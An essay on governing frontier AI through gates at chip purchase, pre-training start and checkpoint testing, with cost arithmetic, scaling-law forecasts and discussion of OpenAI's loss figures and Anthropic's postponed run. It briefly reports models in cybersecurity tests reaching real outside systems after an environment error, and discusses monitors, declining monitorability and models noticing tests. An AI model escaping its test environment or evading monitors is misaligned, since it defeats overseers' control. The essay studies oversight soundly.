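A developer building a one-gigawatt site has paid $20 billion, owes $14 billion and has not yet committed the last $10 billion (the split and the earnings in this example are invented). It expected to earn $34 billion from the frontier model it meant to train there, just enough to cover what it has paid and owes. If it gives up that model and uses the site for other work, it will earn $28 billion. It has already spent the $20 billion and must pay the $14 billion either way, so stopping costs the $6 billion that the other work would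 not recover. Only that $6 billion should count against stopping. The developer can judge the last $10 billion separately, as a new investment.

In general, let $S$ be the money spent, $C$ the money committed, $V$ the earnings from going ahead and $R$ the earnings from other uses. The cost of stopping is

$$(V-S-C)-(R-S-C)=V-R$$

and the money spent and committed cancels out. If the frontier model would have earned $50 billion instead of $34 billion, stopping would cost $22 billion. The additional $16 billion is profit that the developer would forgo, and it would be just as large if the site had cost half as much.

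How much a developer can recover depends partly on how much of its computing goes to the run it wants to stop. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion of this went on research and development, and only a minority of that $5 billion went on final training runs of released models, so those runs took less than 36% of the total. If the pattern still holds, most of a developer's hardware already has other work, and stopping a final run frees more hardware for that work. For example, when Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run, smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

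Recovery is harder when every company stops at once. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and development, meaning work that makes models more able, and 19% to serve customers. When the company cuts the research to 19%, the customers' share rises to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. If the whole industry did this, prices would have to fall to find enough buyers, and revenue would fall if prices dropped by more than about 63%. A company that stops alone can sell its extra capacity at close to the current price, but it may lose customers to rivals with newer models.

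Executives still tend to look at the whole $34 billion, because they approved the purchase and would have to explain to investors why the site is not doing what they promised. Some of this pressure comes from the sunk cost fallacy, but some comes from real debts. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need other funding, such as loans. In the example, the developer owes $14 billion on fixed dates, while the $28 billion from other uses may arrive over several years. A rich company can cover the gap. A smaller one could go bankrupt, and then stopping would cost it more than $6 billion.

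In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, Amodei discussed whether Anthropic buys too little compute, given how soon he expects very powerful AI. He answered that a company that buys for fast growth and is wrong by a year could go bankrupt. A developer that buys less than its own forecast implies will find it easier to stop later. Competition adds to the pressure to keep going because, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, rivals can win customers, investors and researchers every week a company holds back.

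### Forecasting two years ahead

Suppose the developer wants to decide at the time of purchase whether the model will be dangerous. The site order goes out in month −22 and the first capable checkpoint exists in month 2, when theft becomes a hazard. The gate is therefore 24 months before the exposure date. The warning needed is zero for any safeguard that takes less than two years, but a forecast that is to inform the purchase still has to look 24 months ahead. Since a forecast must arrive $W$ months before the gate, its horizon is

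$$H=W+(E-G)=\max(P,\;E-G)$$

If a safeguard takes 6 months to put in place, a developer that decides on it at the purchase must forecast 24 months ahead instead of 6 and gains no useful preparation time. Only a safeguard that takes longer than two years, such as security against the most capable states, needs a forecast before the developer orders the site.

Forecast errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. The table shows how much an ability would grow at those rates and at a slightly faster one.

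| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 5 months | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |

The fastest rate gives a result about one and a half times the slowest at six months, and nearly six times the slowest at 24 months. The rate can also change before the forecast comes due. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site that cites TechCrunch, METR reported in 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities progress had almost doubled in speed over the past year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. A forecast made in 2025 that assumed a constant rate would already have been too low.

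The size of a chip order is only a weak guide to the capability of the models trained on it, and two developers with identical orders could end up with very different models. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, Epoch AI's median estimate, then two years after the order a cluster will be able to do what would have taken nine times as many chips when it was ordered. With 2-fold improvement the factor is 4, and with 4-fold it is 16. The developer can also give a larger share of its hardware to training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this alone could let the computing used in frontier runs keep growing 5-fold a year for another one or two years, even while growth in developers' total hardware slowed.

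Some decisions at this gate need much less precise forecasts. A data centre will probably house several generations of models, so to choose its security, a developer only has to judge whether any of them will be worth stealing, without predicting which one or when. The answer may well be yes for any site large enough to train at the frontier.

### Gating purchases or gating use

Gating purchases is attractive because chips and buildings are hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory or the machines that chip factories need, and construction shows up in satellite images and permit applications. Epoch AI covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites, without access to them. It has even estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government or a rival could use the same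 methods to check that nobody is breaking an agreement. The estimates are rough, though, because Epoch AI works out capacity partly from cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model gives.

A gate on purchases also lets a developer stop before its spending creates pressure to continue. In the example, a developer that decides not to order does not owe $14 billion and has no investors waiting for a return on the site. Epoch AI expects investors to treat large purchases as decision points too, expanding computing about tenfold at a time and checking the returns before going on.

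Satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. The same hardware can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's software or test a safeguard, so a gate on chip purchases would delay harmless uses along with the dangerous training run. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and they cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of a badly reasoned response to public anger.

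The company that orders the chips may not be the one that trains the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster, and a cloud company that orders chips for hundreds of customers may not know which of them will train a frontier model, or when. A gate on new orders also leaves developers free to move chips they already own from running experiments and serving customers to a larger training run.

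A gate on use avoids these problems. The developer may buy whatever hardware it likes but must meet a condition before it starts a particular kind of work. By then it has trained other models and run small experiments for the new one, so the forecast horizon is months shorter. However, somebody has to see inside the company to enforce the gate, and the developer has already spent the money on hardware. The spending is less of a drawback if the developer can use the hardware profitably while it waits.

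Gating purchases makes more sense for companies that no one can inspect. Amodei opposes compute caps on American developers, as the next part describes, but the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that he supports three American bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that aim to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei would therefore in effect gate purchases by Chinese companies. His positions are consistent if the United States can inspect how Anthropic uses its chips but cannot inspect a Chinese developer.

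### The dispute over compute caps

A compute cap limits how much computing may go into a single model or into a company's work on new ones. It is a kind of use gate, but its supporters, like those of purchase gates, favour it because computing is easier to measure than danger. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that limits have to be verifiable and unambiguous, which is practical for computing but close to impossible for the abilities of complex software. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post on compute governance, similarly argues that a run either used $10^{26}$ calculations or did not, whereas ability thresholds depend on disputed benchmarks.

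*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, the last of which is to control the pace of frontier AI. The law could limit the computing power that companies devote to raising capabilities, or it could block the training and deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. UA.News and Diario TI report that Amodei prefers thresholds. A qualified agency would set them, and he does not propose any values. Thresholds would hold back only models that lack adequate safeguards, which fits his view that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

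The main objection is that nobody can apply such a threshold reliably. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the research group AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine what dangers a model will pose, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Their objection is strongest before training, when a regulator would have to rule on a model that does not exist, and weaker afterwards, because tests can at least show that some abilities are present.

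Larsen and Dean, also at the AI Futures Project, instead propose capping capabilities research and development at 15% of each company's computing from January 2027. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for an auditor to check. Their website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks, including descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company has counted as harmless. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

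That estimate is plausible as arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that giving up a large share of computing sets a developer back less than it seems to, because each step in ability needs a multiple of the computing used for the last one. If the computing in frontier runs grows 5-fold a year, cutting it by a factor $c$ sets a developer back by $\ln c/\ln 5$ years. The setback is about five months for halving it and about eleven for going from Larsen and Dean's illustrative 64% to 15%, although this calculation treats all capabilities work as a final run and leaves out how fewer experiments would affect algorithms.

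A cap's great advantage over a threshold is that it needs no forecast of any particular model, but it does require other judgements. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and that there are many edge cases. They claim that extra measures could hold the error in the reported figures to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, a company that reports the permitted 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Someone also has to set the cap, and the right number depends on how dangerous the next few generations of models will be.

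Caps also become less effective as algorithms improve. François Chollet, an AI researcher, compared them in 2023 to limits on the size of databases and predicted that they would not age well (quoted in Willison, 2023). If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a cap on the size of a single run would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to offset the improvement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that rules based on the features of models may quickly become outdated and would be hard for regulators to keep updating. It proposed regulating the large companies that build frontier models, as American law does with financial firms and insurers. That would determine which companies the rules cover, but a regulator would still have to decide what those companies must do before they train a model.

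### Middle courses

A developer can use the purchase to keep later choices open without having to predict the model. One way is to build security into the site. Suppose that shielding, separate networks and secure areas add $1 billion to the cost of a site, and that converting it later would cost $5 billion, including the months out of service. Building them in at the start is worthwhile if the chance of needing them exceeds

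$$q=\frac{1}{5}=20\%$$

The forecaster then only has to say whether the chance is above or below 20%, which is possible two years ahead even when predicting an exact date is not. UA.News reports that Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by training sensitive models on isolated clusters that make the weights harder to steal.

The same calculation applies to contracts. A developer could pay extra for the right to cancel, postpone or resell part of an order. If the right costs $0.9 billion and saves $6 billion when used, it breaks even at a 15% chance of being used. Companies already build large sites in phases, which makes such rights easier to apply. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site to open in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. A developer in that position could decide on later phases after testing models trained in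 the first. A shortage makes it harder to negotiate a right to cancel but easier to resell, since other buyers are waiting. An industry-wide pause would remove those buyers at the same time as every developer wanted to sell.

A developer can also shorten the lead time by obtaining permits before it has the funding, an option Epoch AI mentions, or by preparing land and power and ordering the chips last. If pre-training starts only 8 months after the chip order, a forecast made when ordering the chips has to cover the 10 months until the first capable checkpoint, instead of 24.

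The remaining option is to attach conditions on use to the purchase. A board, a lender or a regulator could approve a site on condition that the developer uses it for customers and ordinary research, and does not start a frontier run there until it has met stated safety conditions. Fist and colleagues propose something similar for the whole industry. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that passed that point would have incentives to move resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation. That preparation would include the logging and auditing that Larsen and Dean describe. With a conditional approval, the developer would know when it signs that the frontier run might not happen, so it could plan its debts around the earnings from other uses. The condition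 would take effect at the start of pre-training, when the developer has much better evidence about the model than when it ordered the site.

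## The decision to start pre-training

By the time a developer decides whether to start pre-training, it has settled most of what will go into the model. It knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, it has chosen the model's design and mixture of training data, and it has results from small runs that used both. It can use this information to predict the finished model's log-perplexity, but a safety gate depends on what the model will be able to do.

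To measure log-perplexity, the developer sets aside some text that the model never trains on. The model goes through this held-out text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that really came next, its error there is $-\ln p_i$. Log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss, is the average error over all $n$ tokens:

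$$\ell=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity $\ell$ of 0. Perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, is easier to picture. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### Predicting the loss from small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws in 2020. A simple version is

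$$\ell(C)=F+aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $F$ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. The floor is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how far above the floor small models start and how quickly the gap closes.

A developer would use the law as follows (the figures are invented).

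1. It fixes a recipe, meaning the design, the data and a rule for splitting a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Every run has to follow the same recipe, because a different recipe has a different curve.
2. It trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, and adjusts the learning rate for each size. The full run will use 10,000 units.
3. It measures all three models on the same held-out text and gets losses of 1.10, 0.98 and 0.89.
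4. It fits the curve. The first tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss by 0.12 and the next lowered it by 0.09, three-quarters as much. Under the formula this ratio stays constant, so each further tenfold increase brings three-quarters of the drop before it.
5. It extends the curve. The next two drops are 0.068 and 0.051, so the loss should be about 0.82 at 1,000 units and 0.77 at 10,000.

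With these numbers the floor is 0.62, and after $k$ tenfold increases in compute the loss is $0.62+0.48\times0.75^{k}$. The three small runs needed for this prediction together used 111 units of compute, about 1% of the full run.

The prediction also extrapolates a long way. The K2 Team's four models followed nearly the same curve, but they covered only a tenfold range of sizes, and this developer is extending its curve a hundredfold beyond its largest small run. It could train a fourth model with 1,000 units, for a tenth of the full run's cost, and check whether the loss was near 0.82. The prediction holds only for the recipe the developer tested. If its researchers find a better algorithm the week before the start, they have to repeat at least some of the small runs.

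### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in the held-out text, and most of them are routine. A fall from 0.80 to 0.77 could mean that the model is slightly better at predicting every token, or much better at predicting the few on which a proof or a cyberattack depends.

Abilities can also appear abruptly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of its attempts, rising to about 8% at 95% per step and about 60% at 99%. To predict this jump from the loss, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the attack has, how the success rate per step depends on the loss, and how often the model can recover from a mistake.

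One way around this is to plot the abilities of earlier models against their losses and extend the line. This works for abilities that earlier models already had to some degree. If no earlier model could do something at all, the line is flat at zero, and the forecaster cannot tell where it will start to rise. The abilities that most need a gate may be ones that no earlier model had.

### OpenAI's figures

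*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, is the fullest public attempt to connect the two. He argues that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that later stages, such as RL, mostly bring them out. OpenAI has therefore tracked loss on held-out data for years as its main measure of progress in pre-training. He released loss values from GPT-3.5 onwards, although competitors can use them to judge where the company stands.

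| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing (chain of thought), which led to today's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | An unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
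| 0.68 to 0.70 | Forecast | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

His most vivid evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it moved to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another, some to questions that former mathematicians on staff had thought about for a long time. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026. He attributes that mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

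He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range, and models to become more aware of when someone is training or testing them.

The forecast drop from 0.76 is 0.06 to 0.08, roughly the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If Pachocki is right that smaller improvements bring larger leaps in capability as the loss nears its floor, the next drop will matter more than that one did. But the forecast is based on a handful of models from one company, and Pachocki is extrapolating from past surprises.

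### What a gate at 0.70 would require

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date. Suppose the limit were a loss of 0.70. Before starting a large run, a developer would have to predict the run's final loss on the text the industry had agreed to use, and say how uncertain the prediction was.

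Uncertainty in the predicted loss makes the limit stricter. If the prediction has a standard error of 0.02 and normally distributed errors, a run with a predicted loss of 0.72 has a 16% chance of ending below 0.70. To keep that chance to 5%, the developer may start only runs with a predicted loss of at least $0.70+1.645\times0.02\approx0.73$. Halving the standard error would lower this minimum to about 0.72, which gives the developer a reason to pay for more small runs and to make them larger.

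If the predicted loss were too low, the developer could make the run smaller. It could also start and promise to stop when a checkpoint reached 0.70. That is a different kind of commitment, because it would have to stop a run that was going well. Otherwise, the developer would have to meet the condition for crossing the threshold before it started. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise argues that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

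A developer can order a shielded building, but a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring depends on research, and nobody knows how long that will take. A developer that made the start of pre-training depend on having this successor would be accepting a delay of unknown length. That may well be the right decision, but it makes the developer more likely to reinterpret the condition when rivals get close.

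Pachocki also wants developers to have tested their safety cases by the time they first use such a model, so part of that work can continue during the training run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Writing one is hard when the model's abilities are unknown, because the developer cannot build a filter against a particular misuse without knowing which misuse to expect. It can only prepare broad safeguards, such as protection of the weights, isolated environments and monitoring, and assume in its safety case that the model is about as dangerous as those safeguards can handle.

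### Objections to the measure

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself, and other people added more within days. The most practical is that companies use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, its total loss is 200. Another model might cut the passage into 200 longer tokens and have an average loss of 1.00, for the same total. The models predict the passage equally well, but the second has a much worse average loss per token. Dividing total loss by the number of bytes removes this difference, and both models score 0.29 bits per byte (one bit is about 0.69 of the units used so far).

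Microsoft provided the first direct comparison. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, gave a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base and put it in the same range as the pre-trained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could do this because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data, an arrangement that Suleyman calls a special case. For other companies he suggests bits per byte and different test sets. Pachocki says developers will find ways to compare if they commit to openness. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons can wait, since the change from one model to the next within a company is the most useful information at first. He has urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, though he suspects that securities law would make this hard for Anthropic before 14 December, when the quiet period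 after its stock market listing ends.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because predicting code is a poor guide to what those models could do. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One version of the worry is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Vladimir Ivanov tested this on open-weight models and reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that it made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. His result weakens the objection but does not settle it for OpenAI's models, which he could not test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out data.

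A much more serious problem for a gate is that loss does not measure what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their loss at all. Mowshowitz says loss misses at least half the picture. In the OpenAI graph he cites, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while post-training and reasoning made the models far more capable. A gate based on loss would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

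Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open models would have continued if pre-training loss had stopped falling. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used a linear regression to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the loss of its pre-trained version. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued at constant loss.

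Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. His estimate comes from years in which developers were free to improve both pre-training and RL. Under a limit, they would move people and chips from pre-training to RL. RL might then improve faster than it did in those years, or it might add less to a model whose pre-training had stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed frontier models.

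A fixed limit would therefore become looser over time. At 6.9 points a year, a model that just met the limit two years after it was set would score about 14 points higher than one that just met it at the start, which is as much as the open frontier gained in a year. Whoever set the limit at 0.70 would have to raise it periodically to keep the same margin. Unlike a compute cap, though, a limit on loss automatically accounts for better pre-training algorithms. For that reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute, but doubts that it is exactly the right one.

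Developers now compete to lower loss. A limit would also give them a reason to keep it high, because a high loss would allow them to continue. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. More realistically, a developer might keep some kind of text out of pre-training, accept the higher loss, and teach the model that material afterwards. Anyone checking compliance would need to see the training data as well as the loss.

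The loss floor is the least discussed weakness, and it affects forecasts the most. Pachocki says nobody knows how low the loss can go. In the worked example, the developer estimated a floor of 0.62 from three small runs. The result would have been quite different if the largest run had scored 0.885 or 0.895 instead of 0.89.

| Loss of the largest small run | Estimated floor | Predicted loss of the full run | Computing needed to reach 0.70, compared with the full run |
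|---|---|---|---|
| 0.885 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 12 times |
| 0.890 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 170 times |
| 0.895 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 2.5 million times |

The prediction for the full run moves by only 0.02 either way, which is tolerable, but the estimate of when the developer will reach 0.70 is nearly worthless. Real developers make more than three small runs, so their estimates are better than this, but anyone who extends a flattening curve towards its floor has the same problem. A loss forecast is therefore good enough for predicting whether the next run will cross a limit, but much less reliable for predicting which later run will.

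The remaining objection is about how to interpret the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale, and Pachocki agrees. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. Pachocki answers that perplexity matters because new abilities tend to follow when it improves, even though it does not correspond to any particular task.

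This is a fair defence of the number as a warning that surprises are likely, and developers can use it that way in a gate. A developer planning a run that will reach a much lower loss than any of its earlier runs should expect abilities that its tests do not cover, and hold the run until its general safeguards are ready. But the number does not indicate whether the surprise will come in biology, cyberattacks or deception, so it does not help the developer choose between a biological filter and a better monitor.

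### Anthropic's postponement

Anthropic held back a run in autumn 2026 without using any such number. It first disclosed the delay publicly in its IPO filing on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights and of its intellectual property. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

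Amodei said explicitly that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The filing did describe some incidents during cybersecurity tests. Four models, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, reached real computer systems outside their test environment because an error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier RL environments. Amodei's account is plausible, because those measures concern models that already use tools and better protection of the weights would not have prevented the error.

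Anthropic plans to use the delay for security and alignment work. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from RL, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The reassigned staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, and they are replacing outside software with programs written in-house with Claude's help. For alignment, Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pre-training data. It has also started to assess whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training.

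January is not a firm date either. Amodei said he could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has not published what would satisfy it.

Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so Anthropic would lose less ground by pausing. Investors did not appear to mind the delay. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI reports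 that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

### The starting date as a gate

Developers lose relatively little by pausing before pre-training starts. There is no partly trained model to lose value during the pause and no new weights to steal, and the chips can run experiments or serve customers. Staff who would have monitored the run can work on safeguards, as staff at Anthropic are doing.

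Six weeks is still a short time for most of the safeguards that matter at this gate. Anthropic decided on the delay before 26 October, and pre-training will begin in January at the earliest. If the first capable checkpoint then takes two months, as in the earlier example, the company will have had at least four or five months between its decision and the point when someone could steal a valuable model. That is long enough to fix known flaws, restrict access and move sensitive work to isolated clusters, but shorter than the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for switching to SL5 after years of groundwork. The delay can give Anthropic better protection against ordinary attackers, but probably not security against the most capable states.

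Outsiders cannot see when a company plans to start pre-training, so the date is much harder to check than a data centre. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that outsiders saw neither the original plan for November nor any proof of when the run will begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Another commenter under the forum post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the weeks on post-training them, as it might have done anyway. Both doubts are reasonable. The filing is the best evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, as the blog post concedes. But the filing gave no dates, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also told investors in it that Amodei's call to pace the frontier does not describe the company's own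 development or release timelines.

Even an honest company may find it hard to say when pre-training starts. Research runs go on all the time and grow as the big run approaches, and Anthropic has continued its smaller ones through the delay. A developer under pressure could describe a large run as an experiment. A workable gate needs a rule for which runs it covers, and predicted loss would be useful for this despite its weaknesses. For example, a company could hold every run with a predicted loss lower than its best existing model's, without having to decide which run counts as the next generation.

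A dated risk assessment, written before training starts, would also help. It would record what the developer expected and which safeguards it thought necessary. An auditor could compare it with what happened, and over several runs people would learn how accurate such forecasts are. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News.

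### Warning needed before the start

How early a forecast is needed for this gate depends mostly on the safeguard. The table uses the exposure dates from the earlier example. The preparation times are the six weeks Anthropic allowed itself, the six months for switching to SL5, and the 20 months that passed before Anthropic had its first ASL-3 safeguards.

| Hazard | Exposure date | Warning needed: 1.5 months' preparation | Warning needed: 6 months' preparation | Warning needed: 20 months' preparation |
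|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Month 2 | None | 4 months | 18 months |
| Harmful actions by the model | Month 3 | None | 3 months | 17 months |
| Public misuse | Month 7 | None | None | 13 months |

The developer can start pre-training without knowing whether it will need a safeguard that takes six weeks to put in place. Work to prevent theft could begin two weeks into the run and still finish in time. No capable checkpoint would exist yet, so the developer would have to rely on the predicted loss, but this is the easiest kind of forecast to make because the run's recipe and compute are already fixed.

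A six-month safeguard is harder to time. Suppose the developer finishes its small runs, and so can predict the loss, two months before the planned start of pre-training. The prediction then comes two months too late for a safeguard against theft and one month too late for a safeguard against harmful actions. The developer has to postpone the start by that much, start on time relying on the general trend, or run the first small models earlier and accept a rougher prediction. Longer pre-training runs would reduce the problem. If pre-training took seven months instead of three and the first capable checkpoint still appeared two-thirds of the way through, the safeguard against theft would need just over one month's warning instead of four, and the safeguard against harmful actions would need none.

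If preparation takes 20 months, the developer has to know about the danger before it orders the chips or chooses a recipe. A scaling law can still help if the developer uses it to estimate when a later run will reach a loss such as 0.70. In the worked example, that takes 170 times as much compute as the planned run. If hardware grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the developer could start such a run about 23 months after the planned one. It needs 18 months' warning to protect against theft, so it has five months left to decide. But if the largest small run had scored 0.885 instead of 0.890, the dangerous run could start only 11 months after the planned one, and the developer would already be seven months late.

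## The decision to continue a run

Once pre-training is under way, the developer can test the model itself instead of inferring its abilities from smaller models. The developer can also stop training on any day and resume from the latest checkpoint. But training continues while the testers work, and once the model starts RL with tools, a dangerous ability can cause harm before any test finds it.

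### Testing checkpoints

The developer needs a rule for when to test. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional computing. Testers would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability, to see what a determined user could get from it, and then score it with and without its safeguards.

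Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase in compute between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, argues for a shorter interval because in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Another ability could plausibly emerge within a threefold increase, and a developer that tested at fourfold intervals might have no warning of it.

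Because tests take time, even a doubling rule leaves larger gaps than it appears to. Suppose pre-training takes 90 days at a steady rate and each round of tests takes 14 days, the couple of weeks that the Frontier Model Forum gives for models near a threshold. When the result for a checkpoint saved on day $t$ arrives, the model in training has used $1+14/t$ times as much computing as that checkpoint.

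| Checkpoint saved | Share of the run's computing | Result arrives | Computing used by then, compared with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | One-eighth | Day 25 | 2.2 times |
| Day 23 | One-quarter | Day 37 | 1.6 times |
| Day 45 | Half | Day 59 | 1.3 times |
| Day 90 | All | Day 104 | The same, if the developer waits |

Just before day 59, the newest result is for the checkpoint from day 23, and the model has had 2.6 times as much total compute as that checkpoint. The developer is close to the threefold step even though it has followed the doubling rule exactly. If the run took seven months instead of three, the largest gap at the same point would be about 2.3-fold.

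The developer could pause training during each round, but the three rounds before the end would add 42 days to a 90-day run. A faster method is to run automated tests, which take days, on many checkpoints and save the longer tests for any checkpoint whose score jumps. The developer can also lower the threshold to leave some margin. Zvi Mowshowitz also wanted a margin because, he argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, no team of testers can draw out everything that internet users will after release.

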